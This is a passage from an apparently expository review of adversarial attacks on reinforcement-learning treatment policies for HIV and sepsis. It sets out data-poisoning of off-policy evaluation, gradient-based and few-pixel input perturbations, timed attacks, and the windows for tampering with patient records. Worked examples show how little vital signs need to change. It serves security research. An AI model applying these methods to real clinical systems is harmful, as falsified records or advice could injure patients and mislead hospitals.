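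Major heart, kidney and liver disease was also 1.7 times as frequent in the interruption group, even though, according to NEJM, that group took only about a third as much medication. Of the group's 40 deaths with a known cause, only 4 were due to opportunistic disease. The investigators stopped the comparison early.

SMART used a simple CD4 threshold, so it did not test the schedule that Ernst and colleagues' policy learned. A more sophisticated schedule might have done less harm, but the trial removed much of the reason to look for one. The simulator's reward also has no term for heart attacks or kidney failure.

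The current US guideline, *Interruption of Antiretroviral Therapy*, advises against stopping treatment outside a clinical trial. It grades this advice "AI", which the US health department (HHS) defines as a strong recommendation (A) supported by evidence from randomised trials (I). Researchers looking for a cure still interrupt treatment, under close monitoring, because they have no other reliable way to find out whether the virus returns.

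The drugs have changed as well. WHO (2026) prefers combinations based on dolutegravir, which belongs to neither of the simulator's two drug types. It also recommends long-acting injections for some people, such as those who struggle to take pills every day. The US guideline describes lenacapavir, which patients receive by injection every six months. A policy that switches drugs on and off every five days couldn't control such a drug.

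The best solution in the simulator is therefore to stop the drugs for good after about a year, which contradicts the standard of care. The simulator remains useful for comparing algorithms, and Nam, Chandak and Brunskill (2024) still used an HIV simulator to test evaluation methods in *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions*. But an attack that succeeds in the simulator isn't an attack on HIV treatment as doctors practise it.

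### Choosing among 312 drug combinations

Parbhoo, Bogojeska and colleagues (2017) worked on a more realistic problem in *Combining Kernel and Model Based Learning for HIV Therapy Selection*. They used the records of 32,960 patients from EuResist, a large HIV database, to train a policy to choose among the 312 most common drug combinations, drawn from a set of 20 drugs. The records include viral load (the amount of virus in the blood), CD4 counts, past treatments and the mutations that make the virus resistant.

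The system combines two methods. The first finds past patients with similar treatment histories. To compare two drug combinations, it divides the number of resistance mutations linked to both by the number linked to either. For example, if one drug is linked to mutations A, B and C and another to B, C and D, they share two of four mutations, so their similarity is 0.5. The method averages these scores over five groups of drugs. It then aligns two patients' whole histories, as biologists align protein sequences, so that similar drugs taken in a similar order give a high score.

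This works poorly for someone whose history resembles nobody else's. For such patients the second method uses a simplified model of the disease with seven hidden states. It doesn't assume that the records reveal the patient's condition. Instead it keeps a probability for each state and updates the probabilities after every observation:

$$b'(s') \propto \Omega(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

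Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, T is the probability of moving from s to s′ under treatment a, and Ω is the probability of seeing the observation o in the new state.

In an invented example with two states, either the drugs work or the virus has become resistant, and the model puts the chance of resistance at 30% before the next blood test. A high viral load has a probability of 0.8 if the virus is resistant and 0.1 if it isn't, so a high result raises the estimate to 77%. If someone replaced it with a low result, which has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 in the same two cases, the estimate would fall to 9% instead. The model uses this estimate in its next decision, so one false result can affect several choices. Each step also lasts six months, compared with four hours in the best-known sepsis policies.

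The model groups viral loads into broad bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 copies per millilitre. Falsely changing a reading from 2,000 to 9,000 would therefore not affect this part of the system, but changing one from 990 to 1,010 could.

The reward also has a threshold at the viral detection limit. If the virus is undetectable, the reward includes a bonus of 5, enough to offset 25 resistance mutations at 0.2 each. If the virus is detectable, a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the viral load replaces the bonus. The reward also rises with the CD4 count. Changing a stored result from just above the detection limit to just below it would greatly increase the reward, even though the recorded viral load would barely change.

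A third component, made of 500 decision trees, chooses between the two methods for each patient. It picked the disease model about 26% of the time, mainly for patients with long or unusual histories.

Parbhoo and colleagues evaluated the combined policy on the records of 3,000 other patients, using three kinds of off-policy evaluation. Its estimated five-year reward was between 11.2 and 12.3 on all three, compared with 4.4 to 9.5 for either method alone and −3.5 to −2.3 for random treatment.

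The policy was compared with random treatment, which is easy to beat, and not with the doctors' own choices, so the comparison can't show that it would have improved on them. With 312 options and up to ten decisions, few patients' treatment can have matched the policy throughout, so the estimates probably depend on a small part of the records, as the AI Clinician's did. All three methods used the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data. In *Beyond Prediction*, a survey of the field, Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) raise a similar doubt about policies that beat existing practice only in retrospect, because such policies may just imitate flawed historical decisions.

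One of these studies evaluated policies in a simulator, and the other used stored records. Neither had a policy choose drugs for a living patient. Anyone who could alter the stored records might be able to change which policy looks worth using.

### Poisoning the records used for evaluation

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes how an attacker can slightly change some of the records used to evaluate a policy, so that a hospital or regulator approves a bad policy or rejects a good one.

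They wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\Delta}\; \rho\big(\theta(\Psi+\Delta),\,\Psi+\Delta\big) - \rho\big(\theta(\Psi),\,\Psi\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every record } i, \qquad \text{at most } \alpha n \text{ of the } \delta_i \text{ not zero}$$

Ψ stands for the original records and Δ for all the changes, with δᵢ the change to record i. θ is whatever the evaluator fits to the records, such as a model of how doctors chose treatments, and ρ is the resulting estimate of the policy's value. The attacker maximizes the difference between the estimates with and without tampering, and reverses its sign if the goal is to lower the estimate. ε limits the change to any one record, and α limits the share of the n records that may change.

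The problem is difficult because the evaluator fits θ again after the tampering, so testing each possible attack requires a new fit. There are also far too many possible attacks to try, since the HIV test used 50,000 records (1,000 simulated patients with 50 steps each) and any 2,500 of them could be chosen.

Lobo and colleagues avoided the search with influence scores. A record's influence score measures how fast the value estimate changes as the numbers in that record change:

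$$I_i = \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial \Psi_i} + \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial \Psi_i}$$

The first term is the record's direct effect on the estimate. The second is its indirect effect, because altering the record changes the fitted model, which in turn changes the estimate. For small changes, the total effect of an attack is roughly each record's influence multiplied by its change, summed over all records.

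The attack then has four steps:

1. Fit the model to the untouched records and calculate every influence score.
2. Select the records with the largest scores, up to the permitted share.
3. Change each one in the direction that moves the estimate most. Under the type of budget used in the main tests, this means spending the whole allowance on the one number in the record that has the most influence.
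4. Try different sizes of change, up to the limit, and keep the largest that still moves the estimate the right way. This step is needed because the influence scores are only reliable for small changes.

A single record can have very little influence on a policy's estimated value. Suppose the estimate is 10, and raising one number in a record by 1 unit lowers it by 0.002. With a budget of 5 units per record, altering this record lowers the estimate by only 0.01. But altering 2,500 records with the same influence lowers it by about 25, to about -15, so the policy appears to do harm.

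### Weighted importance sampling with two patients

The team attacked five methods of off-policy evaluation. One of them, weighted importance sampling, is also among the three that Parbhoo and colleagues used. It estimates a policy's value as

$$V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, g_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where gᵢ is the total discounted reward of patient i and wᵢ is that patient's weight. The weight compares the new policy's probability of giving each recorded treatment, π, with the estimated probability that doctors would give it, π_b.

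In a simple example, two patients each have two treatment decisions, and both receive what the new policy recommends each time. For patient A, the doctors' estimated probabilities of choosing those treatments were 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a weight of 1 ÷ 0.25, or 4. For patient B they were 0.8 and 0.625, which gives a weight of 2. If A's total reward is 10 and B's is 4, the weighted estimate is (4 × 10 + 2 × 4) ÷ 6, or 8. Ordinary importance sampling divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights, and gives 48 ÷ 2, or 24. That is more than either patient's reward, although such errors tend to average out over many patients.

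Suppose an attacker alters the data recorded before A's second treatment, so that the treatment looks unusual for such a patient and its estimated probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05. A's weight rises from 4 to 40. The ordinary estimate rises from 24 to 204, but the weighted estimate rises only from 8 to about 9.7. As long as the rewards are genuine, a weighted average can't go above the highest patient total or below the lowest.

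This protection is limited. If B's reward had been −10 instead of 4, the same attack would have moved the weighted estimate from 3.3 to 9.0. The protection would not hold against an attacker who could also change the recorded outcomes, since A now carries 95% of the weight. In their experiments, Lobo and colleagues altered only the patients' recorded states, although their method can also alter rewards.

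### Results in the HIV simulator

Lobo and colleagues report that corrupting 3% to 5% of the observed states produced an error of more than 340% in a policy's estimated value in the HIV simulator. The attack in that test pushed the estimate down, so an error of 340% would turn an estimated value of 10 into −24 and make a good policy look harmful. Their main results table gives the corrupted share as 1.0, which would mean every record by their definition. But a separate run at 5% gave an error of 334% for the same method, so the 340% figure seems about right.

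The damage depended heavily on the evaluation method. The table below shows the errors from the 5% run in the HIV simulator and from Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a policy drives a car up a hill.

| Evaluation method | How it works | Error, HIV | Error, Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimisation | Fits Q-values to the records and averages them over the starting states | 334% | Under 0.1% |
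| Weighted doubly robust | Corrects fitted Q-values using normalised weights | 118% | Under 0.1% |
| Per-decision importance sampling | Weights each reward by the choices made up to that point | 1.6% | 98–100% |
| Consistent per-decision importance sampling | Does the same, but divides by the sum of the weights at each step | 0.2% | 47–99% |
| Weighted importance sampling | Weights each patient's total reward and divides by the sum of the weights | Under 0.01% | 100% |

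Lobo and colleagues suggest that the last two methods were more robust because dividing by the sum of the weights reduces the importance of any single record. The two-patient example shows how this could work. But normalisation can't be the whole explanation in the HIV simulator, because per-decision importance sampling doesn't normalise its weights and its error was still only 1.6%. The two methods that failed there are the ones that fit Q-values, so the failures probably came from the fitted Q-values. The simulated patients may also have had similar total rewards, in which case no change in the weights could move the average far.

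The results were almost reversed on Mountain Car, where weighted importance sampling had an error of 100% and the two methods that failed on HIV were barely affected. The HIV result is therefore not enough reason to treat weighted importance sampling as a safe choice for medical data. Not every medical test produced large errors. In a cancer simulator, no method's error was above about 11%.

Comparing the results of several methods might reveal tampering, since an attack designed for one method may barely change the result of another. Parbhoo and colleagues' three methods would have allowed such a comparison, but Lobo and colleagues did not test comparing methods as a defence.

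Random changes of the same size had little effect, so the attacker had to calculate how to alter the records. In the HIV and cancer simulators, changing randomly chosen records, each in its most damaging direction, worked nearly as well as changing the most influential ones. Lobo and colleagues think the records in those simulators had similar influence. Someone who could alter only one clinic's data might therefore do about as much damage per record as someone with access to the whole database.

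Standard tools for spotting unusual data were not much help in finding the altered records. In the HIV test against the doubly robust method, one tool flagged 47% of the altered records but also 16% of the genuine ones. With 5% of records altered, only about one in eight of the flagged records would be altered. A second tool flagged 8% of the altered records and 7% of the genuine ones, little better than chance.

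It is harder to say whether a clinician would notice the changes, because a change that a statistical tool misses could still look absurd to an HIV doctor. The budget in these tests was half the typical distance between two records in the data, which doesn't seem small. Lobo and colleagues didn't convert it into cell counts or viral loads, and the simulator's variables range from a few cells to hundreds of thousands.

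The attacker in these experiments also knew the records, the policy, the discount factor and the evaluation method. Lobo and colleagues argue that this is realistic in healthcare, where researchers often publish models and data so that others can check them. Their argument is reasonable for public research databases but much weaker for a hospital's private records. Being able to read a public database also doesn't let anyone alter the copy that an evaluator uses.

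The simulated data may have made some attacks harder than they would be in practice. The team generated treatments from the policy it was evaluating, with 10% of choices made at random in the main tests, so the simulated doctors agreed with the policy far more often than real doctors would. When the team raised the share of random choices from 5% to 25%, the doubly robust method's error rose from 118% to 1,489%, while weighted importance sampling was almost unaffected. The tests used only linear models to estimate Q-values, because calculating influence takes much more computation for neural networks.

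After a successful attack of this kind, the policy would still recommend the same drugs for the same patient. The harm would come later, if a hospital adopted or rejected the policy because of the false estimate. The HIV attack lowered the estimate, so its most direct real-world equivalent would be a hospital rejecting a good policy.

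## How a small change to an input changes the chosen action

An attacker who tampers with a live input changes the policy's recommendation for one patient without changing the policy itself. Most of the policies described so far recommend the treatment with the highest score, so the attacker only has to make another treatment score higher.

### The gap between the two best treatments

*Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) uses the term "action gap" for the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, and argues that a larger gap makes a policy less sensitive to errors in its value estimates. The gap also helps determine how much an attacker must change the input.

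Suppose that a policy scores norepinephrine 0.10 higher than more fluid for the man with pneumonia. Suppose also that the gap depends on three of his recorded vital signs in this invented way:

$$\text{gap} = 0.10 + 0.5\,\Delta_h - 0.3\,\Delta_p + 0.2\,\Delta_r$$

Here Δ_h, Δ_p and Δ_r are the attacker's changes to his heart rate, mean arterial pressure and breathing rate, in standard deviations. An attacker who can change each value by up to ε would lower the heart rate and breathing rate and raise the pressure. The gap then shrinks by (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) × ε = ε. Once ε is slightly more than 0.10, the policy recommends fluid instead.

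To convert this into clinical units, we need to know how much the vital signs vary between patients. *The Health Gym* gives the range of the middle half of the values in a sepsis dataset that Komorowski and colleagues built. We estimated the standard deviations in the table from those ranges, assuming a bell-shaped distribution.

| Vital sign | Weight | Middle half of values | 0.10 standard deviations | Change needed if the other two stay the same |
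|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (per minute) | 0.5 | 78.5–99.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Mean arterial pressure (mm Hg) | −0.3 | 75.2–86.9 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Breathing rate (per minute) | 0.2 | 18.7–24.3 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

A change of 0.9 mm Hg in blood pressure has no clinical meaning, and nobody would notice it on a chart. If the record stores only whole numbers, the attacker could lower the heart rate by 2, raise the pressure by 1 and lower the breathing rate by 1. This reduces the gap by about 0.15, which is still enough to change the chosen action. But the best-known sepsis policies average each vital sign over four hours, so the attacker would have to alter every reading in that period, or alter one reading by several times as much.

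In a linear example like this one, the smallest budget that changes the action is the gap divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. If every weight were a tenth as large, the attacker would need to change each value by a full standard deviation, or 8.7 mm Hg for the pressure. So a policy with large gaps can still be easy to attack if its scores change steeply with the input.

Ordinary measurement errors are less dangerous because they rarely all push the score in the same direction. If each of the three values were off by 0.10 standard deviations in a random direction, all three errors would favour fluid only one time in eight. When all the weights are the same size, the effect of a deliberate change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the typical effect of random errors grows only with the square root of that number. Deliberate changes would then have about 7 times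 the typical effect of random ones for a policy with 48 inputs, and 84 times for one that reads an image of 84 by 84 pixels.

Similarly, *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) found that deliberate attacks almost disabled ordinary policies in three Atari games, while random noise within the same size limit did little harm.

### Patients near a cluster boundary

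Because the AI Clinician gives everyone in a cluster the same recommendation, what protects a patient is the distance to the boundary with the next cluster. If c₁ is the centre of his own cluster and c₂ is the centre of another, an attacker who may change every value by up to ε can move him across when

$$2\varepsilon \sum_i |c_{2,i} - c_{1,i}| > \lVert x - c_2 \rVert^2 - \lVert x - c_1 \rVert^2$$

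Suppose the man's squared distance is 40 to his own centre and 41 to the next, and the two centres differ by 0.5 standard deviations on each of the 48 variables. These differences add up to 24, and a change of just over 0.02 standard deviations in every value moves him to the other cluster. But some variables, such as his age, are hard to alter without anyone noticing. If the attacker changes only three vital signs, each must move by 0.33 standard deviations, or about 3 mm Hg for blood pressure. For a patient further from the boundary, with squared distances of 40 and 50, the same three values would have to move by 3.3 standard deviations, or about 29 mm Hg for blood pressure.

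The AI Clinician is therefore easy to attack for some patients and very hard for others. Its developers did not report how many patients are close to a boundary where the recommended dose also changes.

### How much harm a changed action does

When the scores are Q-values, the gap between two actions also estimates how much the expected outcome falls if the policy chooses the lower-scoring one. If norepinephrine has a Q-value of 0.68 and fluid 0.64, the policy estimates that switching to fluid for one time step lowers the expected outcome by 0.04. The easiest swaps to cause therefore tend to matter least. This is also true of the sepsis policies' dose grid, where two neighbouring levels can differ by a trivial amount of fluid. To do serious harm in one step, an attacker has to make the policy rank a much worse treatment first, which means closing a much larger gap.

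This reasoning has limits. The Q-values are estimates, and they may be badly wrong for the sickest patients, who are rare in the records. An attacker can also repeat a small error at every time step, and a patient who gets slightly too much fluid twelve times in a row may end up with fluid in the lungs. The argument is weakest for the AI Clinician, because its recommendation for the neighbouring cluster comes from the records of different patients. That treatment may not be the second-best option for the man with pneumonia, so crossing a cluster boundary could change his dose a lot.

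The length of the time step also affects how easily an attacker can change the chosen action. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how the action gap shrinks roughly in proportion to the time step when steps are short. As a rough guide, a policy that decides every hour would have gaps a quarter as large as those of a policy that decides every four hours. Its choices would be easier to change, but each wrong choice would last only an hour unless the attacker continued the attack.

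### Calculating an attack from the gradient

In the linear example, the attacker can work out the best change from the weights. A neural network has no fixed weights of this kind, but a white-box attacker can calculate its gradient, which gives the slope of the output with respect to every input at the patient's current readings. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the signs of these slopes:

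$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here η is the perturbation, θ is the network's weights, and y is the action the policy currently prefers. J is a loss that increases as the policy becomes less likely to choose y. FGSM raises each input by the whole budget if that increases the loss, and otherwise lowers it by the same amount. For the man with pneumonia, it would lower the heart rate, raise the pressure and lower the breathing rate, as before.

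Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied FGSM to policies for four Atari games. They had to adapt it for deep Q-networks. Such a network always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and a tiny change to the input usually leaves that choice as it was, so the gradient is zero. They therefore used the softmax function to convert the Q-values into probabilities, which do change smoothly:

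$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/T}}$$

T, the temperature, controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best action. They set it to 1.

In many cases, a budget of 0.001 on a pixel brightness scale of 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more. This budget is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the altered image in that format would remove the change. An attacker would need to alter the numbers after the software converts the image and before the policy receives them. Rounding in a patient record could also erase a very small change to a blood pressure reading.

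Huang and colleagues found that, for the same limit on total change, attacks that concentrate the change on a few pixels did the most damage. In one example from the game Pong, the best such attack drew a false ball below the real one. Black-box attacks, which they developed on a separately trained policy, were weaker but still lowered scores significantly in most games, even when that policy had been trained with a different algorithm from the target's.

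FGSM assumes that the slopes stay the same across the whole change, which may not be true of a neural network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recalculates them after each of several smaller steps:

$$x_{k+1} = \text{Proj}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k))\big)$$

As before, L is the loss the attack tries to increase, and α is the step size. "Proj" keeps each value within ε of its original. With an ε of 0.10 and an α of 0.04, three steps in the same direction would move a value by 0.12, and the projection would reduce this to 0.10. In the linear example, PGD would end up with the same change as FGSM.

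Used this way, both methods only push the policy away from its preferred action. Wang instead used PGD to push the policy towards the worst action, and proved that an attacker can do this with only the policy's action probabilities, not its Q-values, if the policy is optimal. A well-trained game policy may be close to optimal, but nobody knows whether a sepsis policy is.

### Attacking only at certain moments

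Huang and colleagues attacked every frame. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) points out that this is wasteful and easier to detect. In Pong, for example, a wrong move matters mainly when the ball is about to reach the paddle.

Their strategically timed attack compares the probabilities of the policy's most and least preferred actions:

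$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

The attacker attacks only when c is at or above a chosen threshold, and searches for a change to the input that makes the policy take its least preferred action. In five Atari games, this lowered the score as much as attacking every frame did, with about a quarter as many attacks.

Lin and colleagues also designed an "enchanting attack", which steers the policy into a state the attacker has chosen. A video prediction model forecasts where different sequences of actions would lead, and the attacker picks the sequence that should end closest to the chosen state. The attacker then alters the input at each step so that the policy takes the next action in that sequence. More than 70% of these attempts succeeded. A medical version would require a model that predicts how a particular patient would respond to a series of treatments. Sepsis researchers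 don't have a reliable model of this kind, which would also help them choose better treatments.

### How Qu and colleagues searched for an attack

In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu and colleagues tested how little an attacker needs by denying it access to the policy's weights and letting it change only a few pixels in only some frames.

Without the weights, the attacker can't calculate a gradient and has to try changes and observe their effects. Such a search needs a measure of progress. Earlier researchers had used the distance between the policy's action probabilities before and after the change. Qu and colleagues noticed that this distance can be large even when the action stays the same, and used the score gap instead:

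$$\tilde{D} = \max_{j \neq o} \pi(j \mid s+\delta) - \pi(o \mid s+\delta)$$

Here, o is the action the policy would choose without the attack, δ is the perturbation, and j is any other action. The measure is the probability of the most likely action j minus the probability of o.

Suppose a policy assigns a probability of 0.50 to norepinephrine, 0.40 to fluid and 0.10 to waiting. The measure starts at −0.10. The table shows two possible results of an attack.

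| | Norepinephrine | Fluid | Waiting | Total change in probabilities | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | – | −0.10 |
| Change A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| Change B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.12 | +0.02 |

Change A alters the probabilities more than Change B does, but it only raises the probability of norepinephrine, which the policy already chose, while Change B switches the treatment to fluid. If a policy always takes the most probable action, a positive score gap always means that the action has changed, because another action is now more probable than the original one.

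The guarantee is only that the chosen action changes, which may not harm the patient. Qu and colleagues argue that any departure from the best action leads to a worse result from then on. That follows if the original policy is optimal and no other action is equally good. If a sepsis policy is wrong about a patient, the attack could accidentally improve the patient's treatment.

They searched for the perturbation with a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates by a process loosely modelled on evolution. Each candidate lists the positions of the pixels to change and the amount to change each one. For every frame that it attacks, the algorithm works as follows:

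1. It creates ten random candidates and queries the policy to get the score gap for each.
2. It keeps the best two.
3. It makes new candidates by combining parts of existing ones and adding small random changes.
4. It repeats this until the score gap becomes positive or it has tested 400 candidates.

There are about 1.8 million ways to set a single pixel in an 84 by 84 frame with 256 brightness levels, so 400 tests cover a tiny share of them. The search was often much faster when it started from the change that had worked on the previous attacked frame. Sometimes that change worked again without further search.

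To choose the frames, Qu and colleagues used the normalised entropy of the action probabilities:

$$\zeta = -\frac{\sum_i p(a_i)\log p(a_i)}{\log m}$$

where m is the number of actions. The entropy is 1 when all actions are equally likely, and close to 0 when the policy is almost certain of one. The attacker acts only when it is below a threshold, which means when the policy is confident. As in Lin and colleagues' attack, the idea is that a confident choice is an important one. Qu and colleagues state this as an assumption and illustrate it with Pong, where the entropy was low when the ball was near the paddle. They did not compare their rule with attacking the same number of randomly chosen frames.

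### What a few pixels did to the game policies

Qu and colleagues attacked policies trained with four algorithms in six Atari games. In Breakout, changing one pixel in each attacked frame, about 0.01% of the 84 by 84 image, cut the reward of all four policies by more than half. In Qbert, two pixels reduced the deep Q-network's reward from 10,000 to 0. In most of the games, four pixels were enough to make the policies fail almost completely.

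Under all three restrictions combined, the attacker reduced the deep Q-network's reward in Breakout from 224 to 13.7 by changing one pixel in an average of six frames out of 535. A policy trained with another algorithm, PPO, also lost much of its reward after attacks on 27 frames.

The rules of Breakout help explain why six frames were enough. The player has five lives, loses one each time the ball gets past the paddle, and cannot win any back. Six well-timed errors are about one per life. The result shows that a policy can fail badly after very few wrong actions when each one is irreversible. Some sepsis decisions may be like this, such as withholding a vasopressor from a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing, but many wrong doses can be corrected at the next time step.

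The changes were small only in the number of pixels altered. The attacker could make each of those pixels as bright or as dark as the image format allows. The equivalent in a patient's record would be to change one vital sign to any value the software accepts, such as a mean arterial pressure of 130 instead of 58. That would probably change the recommendation of any reasonable policy, but a nurse beside a patient in shock would have good reason to doubt the reading.

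### Which parts of the method carry over to patient records

Patient records have far fewer inputs than game screens. *Integrating differential privacy in deep reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment*, which builds on Raghu and colleagues' design, uses 47 numbers per time step. An attacker therefore can't combine thousands of invisible changes, and each value has to change more to alter the chosen action.

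But a small number of inputs also makes the search much cheaper. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering each input slightly and querying the policy both times:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here h is a small step and e_i means that only input i changes. This takes two queries per input, so 48 clinical values need 96 queries, while one 84 by 84 image needs 14,112. Pan and colleagues developed ways to reduce the number of queries for images by concentrating on areas where the gradient is large, but an attack on a sepsis policy would not need these methods.

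Both this method and Qu and colleagues' search require access to the policy's scores or probabilities. If a hospital system displayed only the recommended dose, an attacker could see whether a change had altered the dose, but not whether it had brought the policy closer to choosing a different one. For the AI Clinician, small changes within a cluster would have no visible effect.

Clinical values also have to be plausible together, so a false systolic pressure has to fit the patient's other values and the readings before and after it. These rules limit the attacker but don't necessarily stop the attack. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, white-box attacks on the patient questionnaire still succeeded 33% to 65% of the time under 247 such rules.

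Feedback is also slower. An Atari attacker sees the game score change within seconds and can play thousands of games. The AI Clinician's reward depends on whether the patient is alive after 90 days, and one time step in Parbhoo and colleagues' HIV model lasts six months. Attacks that need only the policy's scores for each action avoid this delay, because the attacker can calculate the gap between those scores without waiting for the patient's outcome. Attacks that learn from rewards would need a simulator.

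The timing rules are the least likely part to carry over to medicine. In Pong, the policy is confident when the ball is close because only one move will save the point. A medical policy may be confident because its training data contained many similar patients, who may be in little danger. The sickest patients are rarer, and their treatment is harder to learn from the records, so the policy may be less certain about them. An attacker who followed the entropy rule, and so attacked only when the policy was confident, might not target the sickest patients.

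The entropy of a deep Q-network can also depend on the scale of the reward, which has no clinical meaning. Suppose that norepinephrine, fluid and waiting have Q-values of 0.68, 0.64 and 0.55. A softmax with a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of about 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31. The normalised entropy is 0.999, so the attacker would almost never act. If survival earns a reward of 100 instead of 1, the Q-values become 68, 64 and 55. The probability of norepinephrine rises to 0.98 and the entropy falls to 0.08, so this would seem an ideal moment to attack, although the patient and the ranking of the treatments are the same. An attacker could adjust the temperature to compensate, but would still have to know what level of confidence matters clinically.

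*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a better definition of a critical moment, based on how much the final result worsens when a random action replaces the policy's. This identifies the moments when a wrong action does the most damage, whether or not the policy is confident. But it requires trying out bad actions, which is possible in a game and unacceptable with patients. A sepsis attacker would have to estimate the damage from old records, with all the problems of off-policy evaluation, or ask an intensive care doctor.

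### Recent attacks that need less access to the policy

Since 2019, researchers have developed attacks that require less knowledge of the policy, and some need no queries while running. They have tested these attacks in games and simulators and on robots.

*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) moves the queries to an earlier training phase. It trains one network to estimate how much reward the policy will collect under attack, and another to generate image changes that lower this estimate. Once trained, the second network produces each change immediately, whereas two older black-box methods in the same tests needed 202 and 400 queries at every step. In a simulated running task, the attack cut the policy's reward from 859 to 1.6.

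However, the training took 800,000 queries to the policy and 160,000 steps in the simulator, even with a learned model of the simulator that reduced the number of real steps. A sepsis patient in the AI Clinician's training data has about 14 time steps, so 160,000 steps would correspond to more than 11,000 patients treated under attack. The queries would be a much smaller obstacle for someone with a copy of the policy, because a computer can answer them quickly.

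*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a substitute policy in the black-box version of its attack. It also accounts for earlier perturbations when generating the next one, so that the errors work together over time. This matters for treatments whose effects accumulate, such as fluid. However, the attack improved on existing attacks that learn from rewards by only about 3%, and the black-box attacker must still be able to practise in the same environment as the policy.

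Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, needed even less information about the policy. Their attacker has 20 recordings of a robot controller behaving safely, and no access to its weights or scores. From these recordings and some practice in a simulator, the attacker builds three models:

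- a substitute policy
- a model that predicts what the robot will observe after each action
- a score for how unlike safe behaviour a situation looks.

The attacker then uses PGD to find a change that leads the substitute towards an unsafe situation and applies that change to the real controller's input.

The attack did more damage than random noise in 12 of 15 simulated conditions. It also drove a small physical robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while random changes within the same limit did so in none of five. The robot's controller used 130 numbers summarising the camera image and the robot's motion, which is closer to a patient's record than thousands of raw pixels are.

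This design is the most worrying for medicine, because records of treatment are easier to obtain than a hospital's policy. Fan and colleagues also found that recordings of a different controller for the same task usually worked about as well. But their attacker practised for about 12,000 steps in a simulator that matched the task, and they did not test an inaccurate simulator. No sepsis simulator is known to match real patients that closely. MIMIC-III records what doctors did, which often differs from what the best-known sepsis policies recommend.

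In a driving simulator, the attack raised the average number of speeding violations per run from 0.01 to about 12, while the reward for driving fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. A test that measured only the reward would have missed most of the damage. Similarly, a test that measured only a sepsis policy's estimated survival could miss an attack that caused more cases of fluid overload but barely changed that estimate.

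An attacker with less access to the policy can have just as much access to its input. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that attacks of this type assume the attacker can reach the channel that carries observations to the policy, or infer what passes through it. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the attacker read every observation and replaced it before the controller acted.

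## The delay between measurement and treatment

An Atari simulator moves to the next frame only after the policy has acted, so the attacker in those experiments could search for as long as needed. A patient's condition keeps changing, but hospital data often sit in a database for minutes or hours before anyone uses them. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu and colleagues did not state how long this gap between measurement and treatment lasts or discuss what happens during it.

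That gap contains two separate delays, and the harm from an error also depends on how long the treatment then continues:

- The input delay runs from a measurement to the moment the policy reads it.
- The treatment delay runs from the policy's recommendation to the moment the patient receives the drug.
- The dose duration is the time for which that dose then continues.

An attacker can mislead the policy through its input only during the input delay. Once the policy has made its recommendation, the attacker would have to change the recommendation or the order. That attack would work equally well against an order a doctor wrote without computer advice, so it isn't a weakness of RL. A clinician can also check the advice during the treatment delay.

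The attack window is the time in which someone can alter recorded data before the policy or the clinician acts on them. The window for the policy closes when the policy reads the data, but a clinician may look at the same chart 20 minutes later. If an attacker changed only the copy sent to the policy, the clinician would see odd advice next to correct readings. To make the advice look reasonable, the attacker would also have to falsify the chart and keep it false until the clinician had decided.

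### A four-hour step on the clock

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use the data from one time window to choose the dose for the next. For the man with pneumonia, a four-hour step could look like this, with an invented 20 minutes for the treatment delay:

| Time | What happens | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00–12:00 | Monitors, nurses and the laboratory record his data | The data for the noon decision |
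| 12:00 | The policy reads the grouped data and recommends a dose | – |
| 12:00–12:20 | A clinician reviews the advice and a nurse prepares the drug | The recommendation, the order or the chart the clinician sees |
| 12:20–16:00 | He receives the dose while new data come in | The data for the 16:00 decision |
| 16:00 | The policy reads the new data and recommends again | – |

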